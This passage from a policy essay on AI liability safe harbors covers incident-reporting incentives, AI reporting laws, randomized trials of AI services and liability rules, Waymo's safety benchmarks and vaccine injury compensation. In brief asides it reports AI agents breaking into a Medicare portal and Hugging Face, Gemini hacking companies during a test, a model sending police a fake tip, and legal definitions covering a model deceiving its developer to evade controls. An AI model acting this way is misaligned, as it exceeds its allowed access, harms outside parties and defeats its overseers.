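As Hoefer points out, a candid account of what failed and what engineers knew is as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as it is to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. Suppose the refill company discloses in its report on the injured patient that managers switched off the lab check in March to speed up renewals and that an engineer objected. Other companies would learn what to avoid, and lawmakers would learn that the injury was preventable, but the patient's lawyer would also have most of a negligence case.

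A company has an incentive to hide things even if a safe harbor already blocks the patient's negligence suit. If the law made the lab check a condition of protection, an honest report proves that the company broke the condition, and the company loses its protection. Lawmakers have four main ways of dealing with this, and they differ greatly in how much an injured person can find out.

Aviation regulators encourage pilots to report safety problems by waiving some penalties for those who do. In December 1974, a TWA jet hit a Virginia mountain on its way into Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by inviting reports of near misses, and in 1976 NASA took over collecting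 them through the Aviation Safety Reporting System because pilots did not trust the agency that could suspend their licenses. NASA removes names before it shares a report. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension for a pilot who filed a report within ten days of the violation. The waiver covers only inadvertent violations and excludes crimes, accidents and pilots with another violation in the previous five years.

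Injured people lose very little under this arrangement, because accidents fall outside the promise of confidentiality and passengers can sue as before. But it would help AI companies less than it helped pilots. A pilot's main fear is losing a license, while a company may fear plaintiffs more than regulators. Individual employees are the closest match to pilots. A pharmacist or engineer who could report a near miss to a neutral body without risking a professional license might reveal things the company would not. Because the reports are voluntary, they help identify hazards but can't be used to calculate rates.

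A law can go further and bar the use of reports in court, as Congress did in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. The act will require operators of power grids, hospitals and similar services to report serious cyberattacks. Plaintiffs may not use these reports, or documents the company created solely to prepare them, as evidence or demand them in discovery. Other records, such as the underlying logs, remain available. Nobody knows yet how well this works, because the rule putting the mandate into effect was still awaiting White House review in November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026).

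Under this approach, what the patient can find out depends on whether the government publishes the report. If it does, she cannot show the report to a jury, but she learns that the lab check was off in March and can demand the logs and question the engineer. If the report is secret as well as inadmissible, she may never know what to ask for. Air-crash investigations follow a workable compromise. The National Transportation Safety Board publishes its reports, and the law keeps its conclusions about the cause of a crash out of damages suits but lets plaintiffs use the investigators' factual findings.

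Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would create a public database of AI incidents from voluntary submissions, with the affected parties anonymized. The submissions would be exempt from public-records laws, and a company would not lose any legal privilege by making one. But the bill does not stop a plaintiff who learns of a submission from using it in court, so a cautious lawyer would probably advise a company against submitting reports. A patient would also struggle to find out that a submission about her existed.

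Immunity for the incident itself would give the company the strongest reason to report, but it would also hurt the patient most. She would lose her claim and the discovery that comes with it, so she would know only what the company chose to write and the government chose to publish. A company that knew its software was dangerous could also report every injury promptly and owe nothing. US antitrust law has a better model. The first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess can escape criminal charges, and if it helps its victims with their case, it owes them only their actual losses instead of the usual triple damages. An AI law could similarly limit what a company owes if it gives the facts to the person it injured.

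The remaining option is to penalize companies that fail to report. General Motors paid $35 million in 2014, then the legal maximum, for reporting its ignition-switch defect late, which was about two hours' revenue. A small penalty can work only if companies expect auditors to catch them. Suppose that reporting an incident brings a $200,000 claim that would otherwise never come. If an auditor finds a concealed incident, the company pays the claim and a $1 million fine. The average cost of concealment is then $1.2 million times the chance of getting caught, so reporting is cheaper only if that chance is above one in six. Now suppose that a bar on using reports in court cuts the expected cost of reporting to $20,000, and that concealed incidents get no such protection. A chance just above one in 60 is then enough, so lawmakers who protect honest reports can rely on far less auditing.

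Penalties for omissions work well for the patient as long as she receives the report. However, they are better at getting facts disclosed than explanations, because an auditor can prove that the company left out a hospital admission but rarely that it left out an engineer's doubts.

The facts and the analysis therefore need different rules. The company should have to report what happened, which version was running and which safeguards were on, and give the same information to the patient, who could use it in court. Its analysis of why things went wrong could be made public, with patients' identities removed, but be inadmissible in court. If the company honestly reports that it broke a condition, the affected patients should be able to sue, but the company should keep its protection for everything else it does. Deliberate concealment should end all protection from the date the concealment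 began, and the affected patients' deadline to sue should not start until they learn the facts. Under these rules, the company would still take some risk by reporting honestly, but much less than by hiding an injury.

### Current duties and their gaps

No existing AI law comes close to this. Companies have mostly decided for themselves what to disclose and when. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) recounts that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologized and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. After Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when a newspaper asked for comment.

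California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law counts four kinds of event:

- tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion in damage
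- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's deception of its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

OpenAI's July 2026 disclosure that its agents had broken into Hugging Face showed how narrow this definition is. California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September brief from the AI policy research group GovAI. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which take effect at the beginning of 2027, shorten the deadline to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition. Fischer and Presta judge that no AI breakout so far has clearly met that definition.

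The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the office, which found the report insufficient and opened an investigation. It's unclear, however, whether OpenAI had to report the breach at all. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment, and the breach arguably caused none of these. The European Commission has said that cybersecurity breaches count, but its guidance is not binding.

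Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no general federal duty to disclose dangerous AI behavior. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it matters to investors, and every state requires notice when certain personal data leaks. A company that discovers alarming behavior in testing may fall under neither rule. The White House task force called its October demand for disclosure and repair "not optional," but Curi and colleagues note that the task force did not explain the consequences of failing to comply.

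GovAI would extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. The case for this is strong. According to a Reuters headline, OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before the main attack. A near-miss rule might have brought the probing to light in time, if OpenAI had noticed it. GovAI also wants independent investigations of serious cases, rules on which data developers must preserve, more reliable ways to trace an agent to its owner, and follow-up to make sure companies fix what failed. To encourage candor, it recommends pilot safe harbors for early reporting. A pilot makes sense because there is little direct evidence on which protections make AI companies more forthcoming.

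Even with these changes, the laws would focus on the developers of powerful models. SB 53 would not require the refill company to report that its patient went to the hospital. The federal guidance has a similar limit. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the guidance leaves victims exposed. One of the guidance's ten practices calls for coordinating with affected parties, but all ten are voluntary. A safe harbor for deployers would need an almost entirely new reporting duty.

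### Relief for companies that AI attacks

In November 2026 the White House task force urged federal agencies to give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily report cybersecurity weaknesses and incidents in good faith. The beneficiaries would be companies affected by AI-driven cyberattacks, according to Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026), which summarizes a newsletter from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research group. The task force argued that advances in AI may have made existing security standards outdated. It also asked for less duplication in reporting rules and more protection of infrastructure operators from punitive action.

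Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) reports that, at its November 12 meeting, the task force discussed how operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, could report attacks without fearing legal consequences. It separately discussed national standards under which AI developers would report safety incidents. If an escaped agent broke into a bank, the legal flexibility would help the bank but not the agent's developer. Some machine-written summaries have wrongly described this flexibility as a shield for AI developers.

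The proposal resembles the aviation waiver more than a liability safe harbor. It offers forbearance by regulators, but the bank's customers could still sue over stolen data, so it may not persuade a bank that worries more about those lawsuits than about its regulators. A 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats is due to expire in December, which could make companies even more cautious.

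Lawmakers could still use the recommendation to learn whether a waiver makes companies more willing to report voluntarily. Agencies could offer the waiver in one sector before another and count voluntary reports in both. Reports would need to rise faster in the sector with the waiver, because an increase in both sectors might only mean that attacks had become more common.

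## Comparison arms: finding out what would have happened without the AI

Even complete injury reports can't show whether an AI service does more harm than good. Some of its patients would have been injured under ordinary care too, and the reports leave out the injuries the service prevented.

A comparison arm solves both problems if researchers count the same outcome in both groups. Bad renewals add hospital admissions among the refill company's patients and timely renewals prevent some, so the difference in admissions between the groups is the net effect.

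### The effect of the AI and the effect of the protection

When a safe harbor is about to expire, lawmakers have to decide whether to keep the protection, and a product can be worth having even if the protection is not. Suppose the yearly admission rates are these (the figures are invented):

| Arrangement | Admissions per 10,000 patients |
|---|---|
| Ordinary care | 60 |
| Service, and patients can sue the company | 40 |
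| Service, and the company is protected | 50 |

A trial that compared only the protected service with ordinary care would show a rate of 50 admissions rather than 60, and lawmakers would probably renew the protection. But the protection added 10 admissions, perhaps because the company stopped paying for a pharmacist's review. Letting the protection expire would lower the rate to 40 if the company stayed in business, but raise it to 60 if the company left. Lawmakers therefore also need to know whether the company would operate without protection.

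Researchers measure the effect of the AI by comparing people who have the service with people who don't, and the effect of the liability protection by comparing protected companies with unprotected ones that offer the same kind of service. Perault and Brennen propose a "policy product trial" for generative AI, which would test new products and new rules at the same time. If every participant in such a trial gets both, nobody can tell which one produced the result.

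### Assigning people to the AI or to ordinary care

The most reliable way to measure the AI's effect is to assign patients at random. Abramowicz, Ayres and Listokin explain in *Randomizing Law* (2011) that in a large sample, chance makes the groups alike even in unrecorded ways, such as how carefully patients follow instructions. Random assignment should begin at launch, while places are scarce, to avoid the recruitment problem that Makena's researchers had.

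A randomized comparison can still become biased if patients who have trouble with the service quit and researchers lose track of them. The service then looks safer than it is. Researchers can avoid this by following everyone through hospital and death records.

Patients may also switch groups. Suppose the service cuts admissions from 60 to 40 per 10,000, but 15 percent of the patients assigned to it never use it, and 25 percent of the comparison group sign up on their own. The groups then have 43 and 55 admissions per 10,000, a difference of only 12. Moving the switchers to the other group would be a mistake, because they may be sicker or more determined than everyone else. Abramowicz and colleagues recommend keeping the original groups and dividing the difference by the gap in actual use. Here 85 percent of one group and 25 percent of the other used the service, so the corrected effect is

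12 / (0.85 − 0.25) = 20.

The correction is exact only if the service works as well for the switchers as for other patients.

Randomizing individuals works poorly when the service also affects people who don't have it. If software takes over routine renewals, doctors may have more time for patients in the comparison group. Those patients' health then improves too, which makes the service look less beneficial than it is. Early trials of deworming drugs had this problem because treating some people also protected others nearby. Researchers got a better estimate by randomizing whole areas. A refill trial could likewise randomize clinics or counties. Abramowicz and colleagues advise using the smallest unit that keeps the groups from affecting each other much, because larger units leave fewer to randomize, which reduces statistical power.

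In a staggered rollout, every clinic eventually gets the service, but a lottery decides the order. If the company chose the order instead, it could start with the best-run clinics and make the service look better than it is. If 40 clinics join ten at a time, three months apart, those still waiting serve as the comparison group for those that have started. Clinics are likely to accept waiting more readily than never getting the service. Researchers have to separate the effect of the service from whatever else changes over those months, such as the start of flu season. The comparison also ends when the last ten clinics join after nine months, so researchers can't use it to detect harm that takes years to develop.

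The cheapest option is to compare users with similar patients from earlier years, called matched historical controls. It may be the only option for a product that everyone already has. But users may differ from earlier patients in ways the records don't show. Suppose people who are comfortable with apps have 40 admissions per 10,000 and other people have 80. If 80 percent of the service's users are comfortable with apps, compared with 40 percent of earlier patients, the expected rates are 48 for users and 64 for earlier patients. The service would appear to prevent a quarter of admissions even if it did nothing. Researchers could not match patients on this trait, because medical records rarely mention whether someone is comfortable with apps.

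### Assigning companies to protection

To measure the effect of the liability protection, lawmakers would have to randomize companies or places rather than patients. A company runs the same software for everyone, so it can't easily take less care with the half of its patients who are unable to sue.

Suppose 40 companies apply for a safe harbor and 20 get it by lottery. If 18 of the 20 losers launch their services anyway, most companies didn't need the protection. If only four do, fear of lawsuits is a serious barrier. Either result would be much better evidence than the industry surveys Congress relied on in 1998. But if only four launch, injury rates would be harder to compare, because those four are probably the companies most confident that their products are safe.

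The losers would also have little reason to share data, so every applicant should have to agree to report its results whether it wins or loses. Abramowicz and colleagues warn that companies may act differently or report misleading data to influence the outcome. They worry less about this when many companies take part, but 40 is not many. If protected companies can charge less because they pay less for insurance, unprotected rivals might also cut corners on safety to compete, which would make the protection look safer than it is.

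If one applicant has half of all the patients, the result depends largely on whether that company wins the lottery. Lawmakers could pair similar companies and hold a lottery within each pair, or protect each company in some randomly chosen counties and leave it liable in others. Randomizing counties would show whether a company cuts back on local staff where it is protected, but not whether it takes less care with software it uses everywhere.

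The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, has run an experiment of this kind. From May 2005 to August 2007, it lifted certain restrictions on short selling, or betting that a share price will fall, for some of the companies in an index of 3,000. It ranked the companies by stock exchange and trading volume and chose every third one, without asking for volunteers. Short selling was about 8 percent lower where the restrictions still applied, but the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices, a measure of how smoothly a market works, was no different. Supporters of the restrictions could still argue that they would help in a market crash, which the experiment couldn't test because it ended before the crash of 2008.

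### Objections to randomizing the law

One objection to comparison arms is that the law should treat similar people alike. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin attacked what he called checkerboard laws, such as an abortion ban that applies only to women born in even years, because a legislature would have to accept a principle for half the population and reject it for the rest. In a 1973 ruling that Abramowicz and colleagues call the leading case, however, Judge Henry Friendly wrote that the Constitution does not force a state either to "do nothing or plunge into statewide action." Abramowicz and colleagues answer Dworkin's objection by arguing that an experiment applies one principle to everybody, the need to find out what works. That argument is convincing only while nobody knows what works, so a trial should stop early if one group is clearly doing worse.

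Another objection is that nobody should be part of an experiment without consent. Abramowicz and colleagues answer that doctors need consent because treatment affects a patient's body, whereas legislatures change legal rules for everyone without asking each person's consent. They argue that a legislature that may change a rule for everyone may also change it for a randomly chosen group. They add that an experiment limited to volunteers can test only rules that people would choose.

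This answer works better for short selling than for a safe harbor. The company volunteers for the protection, but its patients give up the right to sue, and they may be physically injured if the company becomes less careful. Assigning patients to software that renews their prescriptions is also medical research, which normally requires their consent regardless of the liability rule.

Bystanders raise a harder problem, because they never agreed to take part. A patient who did agree may faint at the wheel after a bad renewal and hit a pedestrian. *Randomizing Law* implies that the pedestrian has no more right to refuse than anyone put at risk by a new speed limit. Lawmakers can avoid the dispute by protecting the company only from claims by people who consented, so that the pedestrian can still sue. The refill company would still be protected from most claims, because its patients bear most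 of the risk, but a driverless-car company would get almost no protection, because many of its potential victims are on foot or in other cars.

Abramowicz and colleagues also hope that experiments will help break political deadlocks, because each side should expect the results to prove it right. But this works only if the two sides disagree about facts. Klobuchar and Blackburn want opposite things from Section 230, so a trial would not resolve their disagreement.

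### How many people a comparison needs

Serious harms are usually rare, so a trial may need a very large number of people to detect them. If *p*₁ is the rate of harm without the AI and *p*₂ is the higher rate that researchers want to be able to detect, the number of people needed in each arm is about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

The 7.85 comes from the conventional choices of 5 percent significance, which is the chance of finding a difference when there is none, and 80 percent power, which is the chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

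| Rate without the AI | Rate to detect | People in each arm |
|---|---|---|
| 60 in 10,000 | 120 in 10,000 | 3,900 |
| 60 in 10,000 | 75 in 10,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 | 23,500 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 in 100,000 | 2.35 million |

To detect a doubling in the rate of harm, a trial needs about 70 harmful events across both arms, however many people it enrolls. This is a good reason to count hospital admissions, which are more common, instead of deaths. It also means a trial with 10,000 patients in each arm could easily miss a 25 percent increase in admissions.

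Randomizing clinics takes even more patients, because people at the same clinic tend to have similar outcomes. With *m* patients per clinic, researchers must multiply the number in the table by

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *ρ* measures that similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. With 500 patients per clinic and a *ρ* of only 0.01, the multiplier is about 6. Detecting a doubling from 60 admissions per 10,000 then takes about 23,300 patients in each arm, or 47 clinics, instead of 3,900 patients.

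Even if a company has seen no harm, the true rate of harm may not be zero. If that rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* uses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so researchers can be 95 percent confident that the rate is no higher than that (the "rule of three"). No harm in 3,000 uses therefore rules out only rates above about 1 in 1,000, and at that rate a million uses would harm about 1,000 people. This calculation assumes that the company noticed and reported every case. If it reports only half, 3,000 uses without a report rule out only rates above about 1 in 500.

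### A randomized trial of AI in breast screening

Researchers in Sweden have shown that a large randomized trial of AI is practical. In the MASAI trial, they randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. Half got Sweden's standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. For the other half, according to Lund University, AI scored the risk in each mammogram, used the score to send it to one radiologist or two, and marked suspicious areas.

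*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial whose main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years of the last one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The trial tested whether AI-supported screening was no worse, with a margin of 20 percent. The rate was 12 percent lower with AI, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher, so AI-supported screening narrowly met the test.

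ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the 12 percent as a reduction that the trial found. But the difference comes to about 11 women out of roughly 53,000 in each group, and could easily be due to chance. By the formula above, a trial would need about 590,000 women in each arm to detect a real reduction of that size reliably. There is better evidence that AI helped radiologists find cancer. Screening caught 80.5 percent of cancers with AI and 73.8 percent without it, and the rate of false alarms was the same. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, however, so the trial doesn't show how well the software would do alone.

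### Waymo and the choice of benchmark

The driverless-taxi company Waymo had to construct a comparison group of human drivers from public records. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers.

The human figure comes from police records and mileage estimates for the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gave more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also adjusted for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction still about 74 percent. Waymo acknowledges that it hasn't driven enough miles to draw conclusions about deaths. At the national average of a little over one death per 100 million miles,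 human drivers would have caused about three deaths over that distance, and a difference of one or two could be luck.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund, independently reached a similar result. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Per mile, Waymo had 81 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people usually report to the police. Waymo had 76 percent fewer crashes of this second kind in Phoenix, but only 35 percent fewer in San Francisco and 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small.

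Waymo remained liable for its crashes throughout, so these figures measure the effect of its driverless cars under ordinary liability. They can't show whether a company protected from liability would have operated its cars as carefully.

Waymo also had to report its crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) gives driverless-car companies five days to report a crash if someone dies or is taken to the hospital, an airbag deploys, a vehicle is towed, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist, even if they are unhurt. Companies report most other crashes monthly. Penalties can reach $27,874 per violation per day.

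But the order doesn't require companies to report mileage, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. IIHS counted 50 comparable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, two other driverless-car companies, but could not calculate a crash rate for either. In an April letter, IIHS (2026) asked NHTSA to require monthly mileage for each location. NHTSA left the order unchanged in May. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) describes the order as an early-warning mechanism for safety defects. The agency also declined to require reports of near misses, citing the burden on companies. It plans to turn the order into a regulation, which would give it another chance to ask for mileage.

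Waymo chose its own benchmark, which is all human drivers in the area, including those who are drunk or distracted. It defends this as the status quo that its cars are changing. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) objects that being safer than humans is still an unacceptable standard. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* traces much of the argument over driverless cars to companies, critics and regulators using different benchmarks. In at least one case, a stricter benchmark made little difference. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90 percent fewer than drivers of recent-model cars.

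For a safe harbor, the right benchmark is whatever people would have used without the AI. If Waymo's passengers would have taken a taxi, the comparison should be with taxi drivers, but Waymo says no public data exist for them. For passengers who would have taken a bus, it should be with buses, which are much safer than cars. Cheap driverless rides might also lead people to travel more, although by Waymo's figures more than five and a half driverless miles would have to replace each human-driven mile before injury crashes increased. Waymo says it publishes its benchmarks before using them, which makes it harder to pick a flattering one after seeing the results. A legislature should choose the benchmark itself before the protection begins.

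### Models that change during the trial

Waymo's figures combine every version of its software and hardware. The company says, correctly, that splitting them up would leave too few miles for each version, but combined figures can hide a dangerous update. Outsiders may not be able to check for one, because the federal order lets companies ask NHTSA to keep the version name confidential, which a safe harbor should not allow.

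Suppose a trial enrolls 23,500 people in each arm over two years, enough to detect a doubling in the rate of harm from 1 in 1,000. If the developer replaces the model every six months, each version gets about 5,900 people in each arm. Researchers could reliably detect a bad version only if it raised the rate of harm to about 3.4 times the normal level.

It is better to let the company update the model during the trial and keep assigning new patients at random, so that each version has a comparison group from the same months. If lawmakers required the same version throughout, patients would go without improvements, and the results would describe a model that is out of date by the time protection expires. The company should also test each new version on old patient records before release, which would catch some errors too rare to show up among 5,900 people. If an update changes what the service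 does, for example by adding new drugs, it should count as a new deployment and need its own trial.

The comparison group changes too. Patients under ordinary care can ask a chatbot about their medicines, and their doctors may use AI to check for dangerous drug combinations. If those tools improve during the trial, the refill service will seem to get worse even if it stays the same. Lawmakers need to know what the service adds to the care patients would otherwise get, so researchers should let the comparison group use AI and record which tools it uses. If they asked the group to avoid AI, they would be comparing the service with a kind of care that is disappearing.

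Comparing users with nonusers also misses harm to people who don't use the AI. The police who received the fake tip from Anthropic's model, for example, were not using the model. Randomizing by county would capture such harm if it stayed within the county, but an AI agent can send a message or break into a computer anywhere. For harm that spreads this widely, there may be no usable comparison group, and lawmakers would have to rely on incident reports.

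## Paying people who are harmed: vaccine compensation and its limits

If the refill trial shows that the service puts extra patients in the hospital, lawmakers will have learned this from those patients' injuries, and everyone who later avoids a bad service will benefit from that knowledge. But the patient with failing kidneys would lose $200,000, and she might recover none of it because the safe harbor blocks her negligence claim against the company.

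The research doesn't require her to bear the cost of her injury alone, even though she agreed to take part and accepted a small risk of injury. A cost of $200,000 spread over 40,000 renewals comes to $5 each.

Compensation can also improve the evidence. People who can claim money have a reason to report injuries that the company would rather leave out, and reviewers can check those claims against the company's own list. The United States has compensated people for vaccine injuries through a fund since 1988, and its experience shows which harms a fund handles well.

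### The bargain of 1986

In the late 1970s and 1980s, many American parents feared that DTP, the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, damaged children's brains. KFF's *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026) attributes this fear partly to sensational television programs. Families filed nine product-liability suits against DTP makers from 1978 to 1981, but by the mid-1980s they were filing more than 200 a year. Two of the three American makers left the market, and the third estimated its potential liability at 200 times its yearly sales.

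Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, which created the Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP). An injured person files a petition against the Secretary of Health and Human Services (HHS) instead of suing the manufacturer. A special master, an officer of the US Court of Federal Claims who acts much like a judge, decides the case. The petitioner does not have to prove negligence.

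A petitioner has to prove that the vaccine caused her injury, and the Vaccine Injury Table makes this easier. It lists injuries for each vaccine and the period in which the first symptom must appear. If a shoulder injury begins within 48 hours of a flu shot, for example, the special master presumes that the shot caused it unless the government proves another cause. For an injury outside the Table, the petitioner has to show that the vaccine more likely than not caused it. To decide this, courts look for a medical theory, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and a plausible interval between the shot and the injury, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026).

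Awards cover medical care, lost earnings, and pain and suffering. If someone dies, the estate gets $250,000. Congress has never raised that figure, and inflation has removed about two-thirds of its value. The program also pays the petitioner's lawyer, even if a reasonable claim fails, and the lawyer may not charge the client anything more. The money comes from a tax of 75 cents a dose, or more for vaccines that protect against several diseases.

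The act limits lawsuits without abolishing them. Anyone seeking more than $1,000 must go through the program first. A petitioner can then reject the result and sue, or leave the program after 240 days if the special master hasn't reached a decision. But the act also bars claims over unavoidable side effects, and the Supreme Court has read this bar broadly.

In April 1992 an infant named Hannah Bruesewitz began having seizures within a day of a DTP shot. Her parents filed a petition in 1995, one month after HHS had removed her seizure disorder from the Table. Without the presumption they could not prove causation, and the special master denied the claim. They then sued the manufacturer, Wyeth, arguing that it should have switched to a safer design. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 2 that the act bars all such claims if the manufacturer made the vaccine properly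 and gave proper warnings. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected that this left nobody to ensure that manufacturers adopted safer designs.

Her objection would be stronger for AI. Most of what could go wrong with the refill service, including the missing lab check, comes from its design. With vaccines, the FDA at least examines each one before anyone can sell it.

### What the program has paid

People had filed about 30,100 petitions by August 1, 2026, according to *Data & Statistics* (2026), a monthly report from the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the HHS agency that helps run the program. Of the 26,670 decided, 13,310 led to compensation. The program had spent about $5.6 billion, including legal fees. Petitioners now win far more often than they used to. Pearlman told the program's advisers in *Report from the Department of Justice* (2025) that about 85 percent of petitions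 decided from June 2024 through November 2025 succeeded.

A decision takes two to three years on average. Congress fixed the number of special masters at eight and has not changed it, although people filed 62 percent more petitions in fiscal year 2025 than ten years earlier. More than 3,400 petitions were pending in September 2025. Lack of money does not explain the delay, because the trust fund held $4.66 billion and, by KFF's figures, earned more that year from interest than from the vaccine tax.

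The program's legal costs are low, at about 13 cents paid to lawyers for every dollar paid to injured people. Polinsky and Shavell estimated that ordinary product suits cost more than a dollar. The 13 cents excludes the government's own lawyers, and the ratio has been rising. It reached 45 cents in fiscal year 2025, when the average award was about $138,000, compared with roughly $740,000 in 1993. Many recent awards are for shoulder injuries, which HHS added to the Table in 2017. A small claim can take a lawyer as long to argue as a large one, so an AI fund that expects small claims should have a very simple procedure for them.

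Compensation totals are a poor measure of injuries. About 60 percent of the program's compensation comes from settlements in which HHS has not concluded that the vaccine was responsible. Flu vaccines distributed from 2006 to 2024 led to about 3.1 compensated petitions per million doses, and HPV vaccines to about 1.3. This doesn't show that flu vaccines are more than twice as dangerous, because the number of awards also depends on what the Table includes, who files and what the government is willing to settle. Lawmakers judging an AI safe harbor would miscount injuries if they treated every payment as a proven injury, and they would give the company a reason to fight every claim.

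### Pressure on the Table

Control over the Table is valuable, and politicians have tried to use it. HHS published a rule removing shoulder injuries in January 2021, then rescinded it under the next administration. The current secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, wants the program to cover more injuries, including autism. There is no credible evidence that vaccines cause autism, and the program dismissed thousands of autism claims in 2011 and 2012 after special masters had examined the theory at length. KFF reports concerns that adding such a common condition could bankrupt the fund.

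HHS has so far changed the surrounding institutions more than the Table itself. In August 2025 it revived a federal task force on safer childhood vaccines (HHS, 2025). Kennedy also wants to extend the program's filing deadline, which is three years from the first symptom, according to BioSpace's *RFK Jr. Eyes Changes to Vaccine Injury Compensation Program*. In October 2026, HHS announced a clinic for vaccine injuries at the National Institutes of Health, an updated monitoring system and payments to doctors who report suspected side effects (Alvarado, 2026, *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting*).

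Paying for reports may bring in cases that busy doctors would have ignored. It will also raise the number of reports even if vaccines are no more harmful than before, so anyone comparing the 2027 count with the 2025 count will have to allow for that.

### How officials caught a dangerous vaccine

Such reports go mainly to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) set up in 1990. Anyone can file a report, and doctors and manufacturers must report certain events. VAERS is quick and covers the whole country, but many injuries go unreported, some reported events followed vaccination only by coincidence, and there is no comparison group.

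The Vaccine Safety Datalink, which also began in 1990, makes up for some of these weaknesses. It links vaccination and medical records at several large health care organizations, so researchers can count cases of an illness among vaccinated and unvaccinated people, whether or not anyone suspected the vaccine of causing it.

Officials needed both kinds of evidence in 1999. A year earlier, the FDA had licensed RotaShield, Wyeth's vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhea in infants. In trials, intussusception, a dangerous folding of the bowel, had been more common among vaccinated infants (5 of 10,054) than among those given a placebo (1 of 4,633), but a difference that small could easily have been due to chance.

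By early July 1999, doctors had given about 1.5 million doses of the vaccine, and VAERS had received 15 reports of intussusception after it. At the normal rate of about 51 cases per 100,000 infants a year, roughly 15 infants would have become ill in the week after a dose by chance. Only 12 of the reported cases had begun in that week, so the raw count was no higher than expected. The reports were still suspicious because VAERS receives only a fraction of cases, and because 13 of the 15 infants had become ill after their first dose.

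The CDC advised doctors to stop using the vaccine while researchers investigated, and Wyeth withdrew it in October. Piotr Kramarz and colleagues later examined the records of 463,277 children in ten health plans. Intussusception occurred at a rate of 340 cases per 100,000 children a year from the third to the seventh day after a dose, compared with 25 among unvaccinated children. They estimated about one extra case for every 11,000 children vaccinated, which is why a trial with 10,000 vaccinated infants had not settled whether the vaccine caused intussusception.

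Wyeth's rivals learned from RotaShield, and tested each of the two vaccines that replaced it in a trial of more than 60,000 infants before bringing it to the American market. But RotaShield's withdrawal in the United States also made poor countries reluctant to use it. Rotavirus was then killing several hundred thousand children a year, mostly in those countries, where the vaccine would probably have saved far more lives than it took.

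An AI safe harbor could use the same two steps. Reviewers would use reports from a public portal to identify possible harms, such as fainting after renewals of one drug. They would then use linked hospital records to measure how much more often those harms happened to users than to non-users.

### The emergency program

Congress set much harsher terms for people injured by products used in emergencies. Under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005, HHS can shield the makers and distributors of vaccines, drugs and other products used against a declared threat from liability. Injured people generally cannot sue unless they can prove willful misconduct. Their main remedy is the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP), which handles claims over COVID-19 vaccines.

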